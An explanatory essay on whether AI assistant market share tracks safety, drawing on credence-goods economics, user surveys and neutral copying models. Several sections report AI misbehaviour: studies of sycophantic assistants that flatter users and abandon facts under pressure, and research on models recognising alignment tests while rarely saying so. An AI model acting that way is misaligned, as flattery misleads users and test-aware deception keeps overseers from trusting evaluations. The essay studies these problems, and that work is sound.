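# Does market share in AI assistants follow safety or network effects when users cannot judge safety?

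## What does the question ask, and which ideas does it need?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product that a company offers to the public under a brand, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A company can replace the model that runs inside an assistant while the name, the app and most of the users stay the same. An assistant's market share is its portion of all assistant users, or of their total use of assistants. Economists usually expect market share to follow quality at least loosely, because buyers who notice a better product switch to it. But users have much less evidence about whether an assistant is safe than about whether its answers help them.

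Suppose two assistants cost the same and seem equally good to users at tasks such as drafting cover letters and fixing spreadsheet formulas. Assistant A is safer, but Assistant B has ten times as many users. Perhaps B is more useful to each person because so many others use it. Perhaps people picked B because their colleagues had, because it was already on their phones, or because they started with it two years ago and don't want to start over. Or perhaps B had a lucky early lead that grew as people copied each other. None of these explanations depends on safety, and each could equally explain a ten-to-one lead for A, so the size of A's lead wouldn't show that safety caused it.

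Safety quality means how rarely and how mildly an assistant and the company running it cause harm, including harm that users do not see. An assistant can do badly through many small errors in medical advice or through one very rare disaster. The definition includes the company because some harms depend on its conduct, such as how carefully it stores conversations. Many of the harms also fall on people other than the user. For example, an assistant can help a stranger write a convincing fraud email without affecting the quality of the cover letters it writes for other users.

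### Qualities that buyers can judge, and one that they cannot

Economists have long classified product qualities by when buyers can judge them. In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Nelson restated his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which buyers can judge before they pay, and experience qualities, which they can judge only after use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, mention dolphin-friendly fishing methods, which buyers cannot verify by eating the tuna.

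A single product can have all three kinds of qualities. An AI assistant's price and list of features are search qualities, its usefulness is mostly an experience quality, and its safety is mostly a credence quality.

Economists use "credence good" in two senses, as Dulleck and colleagues point out. The first covers expert services such as car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers wonder, even after paying, whether a repair was necessary. They can tell that the car runs again, but they never knew what it needed. In the second sense, buyers know quite well what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, and the usual example is organic food. Safety quality fits the second sense better, because people want an assistant whose maker does not leak their conversations but cannot see whether they have one.

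In Nelson's account of experience qualities, buyers' main power over a seller of tuna is that they can decline to buy it again. Nelson argued that this makes even empty advertising informative, because brands that people buy again gain the most from being remembered, so the heavily advertised brands tend to be the better buys. He also expected large sales to go with good value, and reasoned that brands would then advertise a high sales rank. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, he found six brands claiming to be the largest of their kind and none advertising a lower rank. Six advertisements are not much evidence, but it is plausible that buyers read "most popular" as "good". The argument fails for a credence quality such as safety, because people who cannot tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one will return to both at the same rate, other things being equal. Popularity that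 comes from repeat use then carries no information about safety.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that buyers who cannot assess how risky a company's AI system is cannot adjust what they will pay for it. They could judge the risk by counting accidents after release, but they and everyone else would then be exposed to those accidents.

Users also judge usefulness imperfectly. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. They adjusted in the right direction over time, but still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. The experiment was about how well the systems performed, which people can at least partly learn about by trying them, so it would be surprising if people judged safety better.

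### Four forces that go by one name

People often use "network effects" to mean anything that makes a big product bigger. Used that way, the phrase covers at least four different forces, so market share could follow neither safety nor network effects in the strict sense.

Strictly, a network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct effects, as in telecommunications, from indirect effects that work through a related market. For example, when more people own a type of computer, more developers write software for it, which benefits every owner. Indirect effects are easier to imagine for AI assistants, since outside developers might write add-ons for whichever assistant has the most users.

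Social influence means choosing a product because others chose it, whether or not their use makes it more useful. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Network Effects*, distinguish two reasons for imitating others. People may benefit directly from using the same product, as fax machine buyers did when more people owned one. They may also imitate others who might know something they don't, which can be rational even when it means going against their own evidence. For example, someone might pick the busier of two restaurants because the crowd may know which is better, even though the crowd itself does not improve the meal. Imitation is a poor guide to credence qualities, because it can only pass on information that somebody already had. If no user can judge an assistant's safety, users who copy one another learn nothing about it, however many there are.

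Switching costs are what a person would lose or have to redo by changing supplier. Klemperer's examples include closing a bank account and learning a new software package. Someone who changes AI assistants might lose saved conversations or have to relearn how to phrase requests. Switching costs and network effects both lock people in, but Farrell and Klemperer (2006) observe in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs give a seller power over the buyer it already has, while network effects give it power over other buyers.

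Default placement is the simplest of the four. A phone, browser or office program opens one assistant unless the owner changes a setting, and many owners never do. An assistant can therefore gain users who have not compared it with others and do not know what other people use.

Only a network effect makes the popular product better for its users because it is popular. Even then, they might all be better off with a rival. Suppose a person's benefit from a product is *v* + *b* × *m*, where *v* is the quality that the person notices, *m* is the product's market share and *b* is the strength of the network effect. Let *v* be 5 for the popular product and 6 for its rival, and let *b* be 3. With 90% of the market, the popular product gives each user 5 + 2.7 = 7.7, while the rival, with 10%, gives 6 + 0.3 = 6.3. Each person is therefore right to choose the popular product. But if everyone moved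 to the rival together, each would get 9, which is more than the 8 they would get if everyone used the popular product. Klemperer describes how buyers end up in this position when each expects the others to choose a low-quality product because its maker was successful in the past.

If *b* is zero, users gain nothing from other people using the same product. The popular product then gives each user 5 and the rival gives 6, whatever their shares. A nine-to-one lead for the popular product must therefore come from something outside the formula, such as social influence, switching costs or default placement. Neither version includes safety, because *v* contains only what people notice.

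We can distinguish the forces by imagining each one removed. If companies and newspapers hid all signs of popularity, social influence would fade, but a network effect would remain because the add-ons would still be there. If people could take their saved conversations with them, switching costs would fall. If owners of new phones had to pick an assistant from a randomly ordered list, default placement would stop mattering. The same market share could survive one of these changes and collapse under another, so we can't infer much about the cause of a lead from its size.

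### Social network markets

A social network market is one in which people's choices depend on the choices of others as well as on price and quality. Potts, Cunningham, Hartley and Ormerod devised the idea in 2008 to give a better definition of the creative industries, such as film, music and fashion, than the usual list of industrial sectors. *Social network markets* (Ormerod, Tarbush and Bentley, 2018) quotes their central claim that in these industries a person's payoff is "an explicit function of the actions of others". This wording covers both network effects, as with fax machines, and social influence, as with pop songs, and does not by itself distinguish between them.

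People can't know in advance whether something new, such as a song, is worth their time, so other people's choices are some of the best information they have. Every market therefore lies somewhere between one extreme where buyers consider only the product and another where they consider only other buyers' choices. Markets where most people learned long ago what they like are near the first extreme, and markets for new films and clothes are near the second. A market can also move between them. Cars were a novelty in the early twentieth century, but by the end of the century most buyers knew what they wanted from one.

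Fashion modelling illustrates how such markets look from outside. Ormerod and colleagues cite a count by Godart and Mears of the shows for spring 2007, in which designers used 677 models. More than three quarters of them appeared in five shows or fewer. Only 60 appeared in more than 20, and the most sought-after, Coco Rocha, walked in 55. Rocha is unlikely to have been eleven times as good at the job as a model who walked in five. These markets typically have a few very large winners and also turnover, meaning that new names keep entering the popularity ranking and old ones drop out.

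Ormerod and colleagues extend the idea in a way that bears on safety. They argue that both features can arise when no product is better than another, and also when real differences exist but buyers find them very hard to detect. In the second case, people behave as if there were no differences, so a neutral copying model, in which people copy others at random and occasionally try something new, covers both cases.

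Extending this idea to AI assistants needs testing, and it might fail for two reasons. People use assistants for work and can notice a good deal about how useful they are, so they may choose "as if there were no differences" in safety at most, and market share might follow usefulness instead. Ormerod and colleagues also have in mind buyers who face a very large number of similar options, whereas most people who want an assistant choose from a handful of well-known brands.

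However, markets for novelties settle down as buyers use the products and learn what they like, whereas using an AI assistant teaches people little about a credence quality such as safety. Even once everyone knows which assistant is most useful, for example which one writes the best code, they could still know as little about safety as they did at the start.

### What it would mean for share to track safety

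Even if we had measured the market share and safety of every assistant, the claim that share tracks safety could still mean three things. Evidence for one may not support the others.

Saying that market share follows safety could mean that, on a given date, safer assistants tend to have more users. This correlation is the easiest version to check and the most likely to arise by chance. Five assistants can be ranked by number of users in 120 ways. If every ranking were equally likely, it would match the safety ranking exactly once in 120 times, and match it to within one swap of neighbours once in 24. A looser match among five products is very weak evidence of a link. Even a strong correlation could arise because market share leads to safety, since a company with many paying users can afford a large safety team.

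"Market share follows safety" could also mean that safer products gain users over time. Market shares on a single date can be badly misleading about this. Suppose Assistant A grows from 2% of the market to 6% in a year, while the less safe Assistant B falls from 70% to 64%. Users have moved towards the safer product, but B still has more than ten times as many as A. Someone who saw only the year-end shares would conclude that safety has no effect on market share or even reduces it.

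Finally, it could mean that safety causes the gain. This would be true if fewer people would have used Assistant A had it been less safe but otherwise identical, with the same usefulness, price, publicity and placement on phones. Nobody can observe that comparison directly, and A may have tripled its share because its maker released a much better model for programmers that spring, not because it was safe. Safety could also affect share even where the two are not correlated, because a large effect of default placement can easily hide a modest effect of safety.

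When users cannot see safety, it can affect market share only indirectly. It might do so through people who can see more than users can, such as an employer's security department, or through a trait that users notice and that tends to accompany safety. Such a trait can also drive users away from the safer assistant. An assistant that refuses more dangerous requests will probably refuse some harmless ones too, and a user who meets the refusals without seeing the harm they prevent may well decide that another assistant is better.

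## Can users tell how safe an AI assistant is?

Safety covers several properties, and users can judge some much better than others. The table lists five, with examples of what users would notice at once, discover later, or never learn from using the assistant.

| Property | Users notice at once | Users find out later | Users never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Code that does not run | A tax figure that the tax office rejects | A wrong explanation of a symptom that clears up by itself |
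| Flattery | Praise so thick that it is embarrassing | Enthusiasm for a business plan that fails | Approval that made them less likely to apologise to a friend |
| Data handling | A setting that permits training on conversations | News of a leak | A contractor reading old conversations |
| Resistance to misuse | A refusal | News that criminals used the assistant | Help that the assistant gives a stranger |
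| Hidden tendencies such as deception | A claim to have saved a file that is not there | A "finished" task that a colleague finds undone | A lie that works |

Users can therefore judge some aspects of safety. But they would think an assistant safe if it did well on everything in the second column, even if it did badly on everything in the last.

### Errors and refusals

Wrong answers are the easiest failures for users to see. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, mostly through technology-focused online communities, and asked what frustrated them. The most common complaints in 329 written answers were hallucinations (facts the assistant made up) and content filtering (refusals and restrictions). Most people probably check answers less than these keen users do, and even keen users catch errors mainly in subjects they already know.

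The complaint about filtering concerns resistance to misuse, which is how hard it is to get an assistant to help with something like fraud or a cyberattack. Most users never try to get such help. Suppose Assistant A refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones, while Assistant B refuses 60% and 0.5%. Someone who makes ten harmless requests a day will get about 73 refusals a year from A and 18 from B, so B will seem like the better product. The people who do learn how well each assistant resists misuse are mostly those trying to misuse it, and they also prefer B because it refuses fewer dangerous requests.

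### How much a clean record proves

Many of the worst failures are also rare, which limits what anyone can learn from experience. Suppose an assistant fails seriously with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of other uses, and that the user always recognises the failure. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

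(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Someone who uses an assistant ten times a day for a year without a failure has *n* = 3,650, and can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,200. At that rate of use, this person would see a one-in-a-million failure about once every 274 years.

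Comparing two assistants is even harder. Suppose one fails on average once in 1,000 uses and the other once in 2,000. A very diligent user who tries each ten times a day for a year can expect three or four failures from the first and about two from the second. But about 29% of the time, the safer assistant will by chance fail at least as often as the other.

These figures overstate what users can learn, because they assume that users recognise every failure. If a user recognises only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record bounds *p* at about 3/(*d* × *n*). After the same year, someone who notices one failure in ten can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 120. If *d* is zero, as it is for lies that users believe, a clean record of any length puts no limit on the failure rate. This distinguishes credence qualities from qualities that users can judge after long enough use.

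If a billion people each used the same assistant ten times a day, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 10,000 times a day, and somebody would surely notice. But this helps the next buyer only if someone collects what the users saw. Newspapers and social media collect some of it, mainly failures that make a good story. Courts and regulators see the cases that people bring to them. The company that runs the assistant is in the best position because it has the conversations themselves, including the ones where the user noticed nothing.

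*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much more a company can observe than a single user. The study used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could give the user a badly distorted picture of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study found severe potential for such distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which amounts to more than 1,100 conversations in the sample. If such conversations occurred at random, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a three in four chance of getting through a year without one.

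These problems are more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, which makes personal experience an even worse guide to safety. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and two related problems, such as handing over moral judgements to the assistant, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development. A programmer who sees no problems in a year of use therefore learns little about how the same assistant treats someone who asks it for relationship advice.

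In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The classifiers measured potential for harm, not actual harm, and some of those users may have had good reasons to be pleased. But anyone who relied on the pooled ratings alone would have concluded that the riskier conversations were better.

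### People often rate flattery as quality

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, may explain part of that result. A sycophantic assistant agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve. Several recent experiments tested whether people rate an assistant lower for this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who got approval rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Many people called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of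 the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that users of both chatbots mentioned objectivity about equally often, so people did not see the flattery as bias.

One weakness of the comparison is that the other chatbot was told to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather hear approval than condemnation, but that doesn't tell us whether they would choose flattery over a balanced answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those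 who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so some of the large minority who did not choose flattery seem to have seen the difference quite clearly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with a flattering AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those with a neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social life, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though the difference may not last. No participant could have discovered this difference, because finding it requires comparing the averages of the two groups. Users cannot detect some harms for this reason, even when nobody is hiding them.

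It is less clear whether people also prefer an assistant that gives in on facts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it ended up with the right answer after a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a milder flatterer. They gave the accurate version the lowest scores for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26 out of five). They rated the version told to agree about as highly as the one with no special instructions.

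The participants were debating topics such as the four-day working week, so they had little chance to see the flattering version abandon a fact, and they did not knowingly choose falsehood. The accurate version may also have been rated lower because of its tone. The ratings do suggest that users learn very little from a pleasant conversation about how an assistant behaves under pressure, even when assistants differ enormously in that behavior.

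Some evidence, however, suggests that users can notice flattery. In the experiments of *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants noticed when flattery increased, especially when it went from balanced support to outright sycophancy. In most conditions, they found the assistant warmest when it was supportive but balanced, and less warm when its support became excessive. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that extra flattery did not raise their model's ratings above those of the ordinary version. Users may therefore reward moderate flattery but penalize crude flattery. Even when they notice flattery, it may still influence them, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports for people who saw a warning.

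Sycophancy in a 2025 ChatGPT update became clear only after very many people had the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' judgment. It finished releasing the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough of the model's behaviour, partly through user feedback, to start undoing the update.

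### The protest over GPT-4o

The best-known user revolt so far was also over GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, such as friendship or grief, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many protesters also objected to losing a choice they had paid for.

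According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's safety improvements over GPT-4o. Users could not see a lower rate of unhealthy reliance across the whole population, but they could see a change in the model's manner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". If the reduction in reliance and the change in manner were connected, which is plausible but unproven, users experienced a safety improvement as a loss of warmth.

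The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show what most users thought. Wu's larger collection has 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but it also covers only people who used the protest's hashtag. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o for February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate how many people liked the model, since choosing it took some effort and most users had no reason to look for it. The retirement led to a second revolt, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality.

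Even so, a small group influenced what everyone else got. OpenAI said the first protest had directly shaped its next two models, which had more personality and settings for warmth. In the same announcement, it promised to work on unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. None of these changes has to make an assistant less safe, but they all respond to things users can feel, and users don't campaign for safeguards they have never noticed.

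### Data handling, and whom people trust

Users cannot tell from an assistant's answers how the company handles their conversations. Many do not know the company's policy, and those who read it cannot check whether the company follows it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

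AI users are younger and better educated than the general public, so Zou weighted the answers to match the population of AI users, which she estimated from census counts and published rates of AI use by age and education. With these weights, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Weighting to all adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's figure to 52%.

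More than 80% of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou argues that ignorance keeps people from protecting their privacy more than indifference does. In her regression, people who knew the training policy used 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more tools. But the most concerned people, four points above the least concerned, would use about 0.68 more tools, so concern matters more than Zou's summary suggests. People who want to protect themselves may also look up the policy first, in which case their knowledge partly results from that motive.

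Zou also ran a choice experiment to measure what people would pay for better data handling. Each person chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in three features: whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. In her model, a plan's value *V* is the sum of the effects of its features and its price, and the chance of choosing plan 1 over plan 2 is *e*^*V*₁ / (*e*^*V*₁ + *e*^*V*₂). Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of one dollar converts it to dollars.

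| What the plan avoids | Worth per month |
|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

An average user would thus need a discount of $11.20 a month to accept human review, rising to $15.24 for the most sensitive tasks. Nobody paid real money, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Unlike the market, the experiment also gave people a plain statement on each plan of what happens to conversations, which they had no reason to doubt. That turned data handling from a credence quality into one they could judge before paying. People seem to care about data handling when they can compare it, and they may ignore it in their ordinary choices simply because they can't compare it there.

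People who cannot check how safe an assistant is rely on trust instead. Zou asked users to rank the companies' assistants by trustworthiness. Among people who knew of an assistant but did not use it, 60% put Gemini among their three most trusted, 54% put ChatGPT there, and 41% put Claude there. Among Claude's own users, 76% did so, a gap of 35 points and the largest for any assistant. ChatGPT's gap was 24 points, which puts its own users at about 78%. Claude's and ChatGPT's users therefore trust their own assistants about equally, and Claude's gap is larger because non-users trust it less. However, among the 592 people who ranked both, Claude ranked ahead of ChatGPT by 59% to 41%.

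Zou concludes that challengers earn trust through use, which might mean that using an assistant teaches people something about how safe it is. But her survey measured trust, not safety, and someone may trust Claude because it writes good code. Zou works at a company, Profound, rather than a university, but she is open about her methods and their limits.

She also notes that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to start using it. In her figures, about 43% of those who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. If 58% of the people who trusted Claude tried it, against 23% of the rest, and using it changed nobody's mind, the result would be the same gap between 76% and 41%. Only a study that assigned people to assistants, or followed them from before they started, could separate the two explanations.

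### Professional testers can miss things too

Deception and other hidden tendencies are the hardest properties for users to judge, because careful deception looks just like honest help. Specialists can test whether a model lies when it has a reason to. But AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a model that is honest in tests may still deceive users.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models, in which a simple classifier was trained on each model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from the kind real users send. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier picked out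 the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore carry some information about whether they are in a test, but this does not establish that they act on it. The classifier may also have partly picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

Testers cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicion that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only unprompted remarks would have thought that the newer model suspected tests less often, although it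 identified them more than three times as often when asked.

Testers know far more than users about an assistant's safety because they can try thousands of dangerous requests that an ordinary person would never make, and can compare assistants on identical tasks. But their results can be less reliable if an assistant recognises that it is being tested. This matters most in tests for deception, which are meant to catch assistants that behave well only when observed. It matters much less for wrong answers that anyone can check against a textbook. It hardly matters for data handling, because what a company does with stored conversations does not depend on whether its model recognises a test.

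## What happens to market shares when people copy one another?

People who cannot judge how safe an assistant is can still see which assistants other people use. In the neutral copying model, no product is better than another, so any inequality in market shares comes from copying and luck. Geneticists worked out much of the model's mathematics to describe how gene variants spread when none of them helps its carriers. Anthropologists later applied it to pottery decorations, baby names and dog breeds.

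### One round of copying

The market has *N* people, who each use one product. In every round, they all choose again simultaneously. With probability 1 − μ, a person picks one of the *N* people at random, possibly themselves, and adopts the product that person used in the previous round. With probability μ, the innovation rate, the person picks a product that nobody has used before. An innovation rate of 0.01 means that one choice in a hundred is new, however long a round lasts.

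One round among five people might go like this:

| Person | Product before | What the person does | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | Copies Dev | B |
| Ben | A | Copies Ana | A |
| Chloe | A | Copies Dev | B |
| Dev | B | Copies Ben | A |
| Eve | C | Tries something new | D |

Ben copies what Ana used before the round, so he stays with A. Product A has fallen from three users to two, B has risen from one to two, and C has no users left. B is catching up only because two people happened to copy Dev, though a newspaper might give another explanation.

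C cannot come back, because it has no users left to copy and innovators pick only new products. Each person who copies has a 1 − 1/*N* chance of copying someone other than C's only user, so when μ is small, the chance that nobody copies that user and C disappears is about (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*. In a large population, this is close to 37%.

### Copying alone favours no product

Suppose a product has a share *p* of the market and nobody innovates. Each person copies one of its users with probability *p*, so its expected share in the next round is also *p*. Copying therefore does not increase the leader's share on average. For example, a product with 60% of the users attracts, on average, 60% of the copiers.

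Luck still moves the share up or down. The standard deviation of the change in one round is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a product with a 60% share, that is about 22 percentage points among five people and 1.5 points among a thousand. These changes add up because each round starts from the latest shares and nothing pulls them back toward earlier ones. If several products start with equal shares, their average share stays the same while the differences between them grow.

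If nobody ever innovates, one product is certain to take the whole market eventually. In any round there is some chance, however small, that everyone copies users of the same product, which leaves no other product to copy. The market can also reach a monopoly more gradually.

Each product's expected share stays at its starting value, *p*. In the end the product has either the whole market or none of it, so its expected share equals its probability of winning, which must therefore also be *p*. An assistant that starts with 5% of the users has a one in twenty chance of taking the whole market, however safe or dangerous it is.

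### How concentrated the market becomes

With some innovation, no monopoly is permanent. New products keep appearing while luck removes old ones, and the market settles into a balance between the two. The concentration index, *H*, measures where that balance lies. It is the sum of the squared market shares, which equals the probability that two randomly chosen people use the same product, if the same person can be drawn twice.

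Suppose we draw two people in this way after a round of copying. With probability 1/*N* we have drawn one person twice, and the products match. Otherwise they match only if both people copied, which has probability (1 − μ)², and if the people they copied used the same product, which has probability *H* from the round before. So:

*H*(next round) = 1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − μ)² × *H*(this round)

At equilibrium the expected value of *H* is the same in both rounds. When *N* is large and μ is small, (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − μ)² is about 1 − 1/*N* − 2μ. This gives *H* × (1/*N* + 2μ) = 1/*N*, and therefore:

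*H* = 1/(1 + 2*N*μ)

*What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* credits the genetic version to Kimura and Crow. That version has a 4 in place of the 2 because each animal carries two copies of a gene, whereas each person here uses one product.

*N*μ is the average number of new products per round, and it determines how concentrated the market is:

| New products per round (*N*μ) | Expected concentration index | Number of equal-sized products with the same index |
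|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 101 |

But the products in the model vary widely in size. Suppose a million people get one new product every two rounds, so that *N*μ is 0.5. A formula that Ewens published in 1972 then gives the expected number of products with exactly *k* users as about 1/*k*, which adds up to about 14 products in all. Two or three have fewer than 10 users, two or three have between 10 and 99, and so on in each tenfold band up to a million. The few products in the top band together have about 90% of the users. On average, the largest product has 62% of the market, the second 21% and the third 9%.

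This heavy-tailed distribution arises because products that gain users by chance can then make larger chance gains. A product with one user might gain one or two by chance in a round, while a product with 10,000 users might gain a hundred. Most new products disappear within a few rounds, and the rare survivors have many users for others to copy.

The averages in this example are fairly close to the 58%, 25% and 7% that Zou's survey found for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as people's main assistants. But a different value of *N*μ would give different shares, so the resemblance is very weak evidence of copying.

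Many other processes also produce heavy tails, and a model that seems to fit the data roughly can turn out to fit badly when tested. In *Superstars without talent?*, Spierdijk and Voorneveld tested a related model of chance success that Chung and Cox had proposed in 1994. The model predicted the lower part of the distribution fairly accurately, but statistical tests overwhelmingly rejected it as a whole. Because it works best for the less successful performers, it isn't much use for explaining superstars.

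### How often the leading products change

Turnover offers another way to test for copying. Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007), in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, simulated the neutral copying model with 250 to 2,000 people. Once the market had settled, they counted how many new products entered the list of the most popular ones. For a list of ℓ products, the average was about:

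ℓ√μ new entries per round

With an innovation rate of 0.01, a top 10 gets about one new entry per round. Turnover grows with the square root of the innovation rate, so people must innovate four times as often to double turnover. The number of people made no significant difference.

Bentley and colleagues compared this with real popularity lists. Between 1963 and 1985, an average of 5.6% of the albums on the Billboard chart dropped out each week. When the chart grew from 150 to 200 albums in 1967, the number dropping out each week rose roughly in proportion, from about 8 to about 11. Turnover in lists of American baby names and dog breeds also rose in proportion to the length of the list.

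These results are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because nobody had measured the innovation rate μ separately. They support the claim that turnover is proportional to ℓ, but they could not test the square root. For dog breeds, turnover was 12.4% of the list every four years. The formula converts this to an innovation rate of 0.124², or about 1.5%, but it would have converted any other turnover to an innovation rate too.

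Bentley and Ormerod (2010), in *Accelerated Innovation and Increased Spatial Diversity of U.S. Popular Culture*, came closer to an independent check. They estimated the innovation rate for American baby names twice, once by fitting a version of the model in which people can also copy choices from several rounds back, and once from the proportion of babies with unique names. The two estimates were closely correlated (*r*² above 0.89), but only with a twenty-year lag, which they chose because it gave the best match.

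Steady turnover might also come from frequent product improvements instead of copying. Bentley and colleagues take constant turnover as a sign of copying because, they argue, if products differed in quality, the best would rise to the top and stay there until something better came along. But in AI, something better often comes along every few months, so a list can change steadily even when everyone chooses on quality.

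The formula may be more useful as a baseline, because departures from it can show that something other than random copying is involved. Bentley and colleagues describe earlier work which found that Dalmatians had become popular too suddenly for random copying to explain, and attributed this to the rerelease of Disney's *101 Dalmatians*. Acerbi and Bentley (2014), in *Biases in cultural transmission shape the turnover of popular traits*, looked for such departures in colour words, baby names and music played on Last.fm. Ruck, Bentley and Acerbi (2017), in *Role of Neutral Evolution in Word Turnover*, found that a common version of the random-copying model could not simultaneously reproduce the vocabulary size, word frequencies and turnover in three centuries of English books.

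### Corrections to the turnover formula

Bentley and colleagues found their formula by simulation and did not prove it. In *Bentley's conjecture on popularity toplist turnover under random copying*, Eriksson, Jansson and Sjöstrand (2010) proved that a slightly corrected formula holds asymptotically in a version of the model with overlapping generations, where the population does not all change at once.

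Evans and Giometto (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, ran far more simulations of the original model and found the formula only approximately right. They counted products leaving the list as well as those entering it, so their figures need halving for comparison. They found turnover rises slowly with population size. For a top 10 and an innovation rate of 0.01, their fitted equation gives about 1.0 new entries per round with 1,000 people and 1.2 with 4,000. In a few simulations with at least 100,000 people and lists of 200 or 400 products, ℓ√μ overestimated turnover by 7% to 18%. Errors of this size hardly matter for most real data, because nobody knows the innovation rate that precisely.

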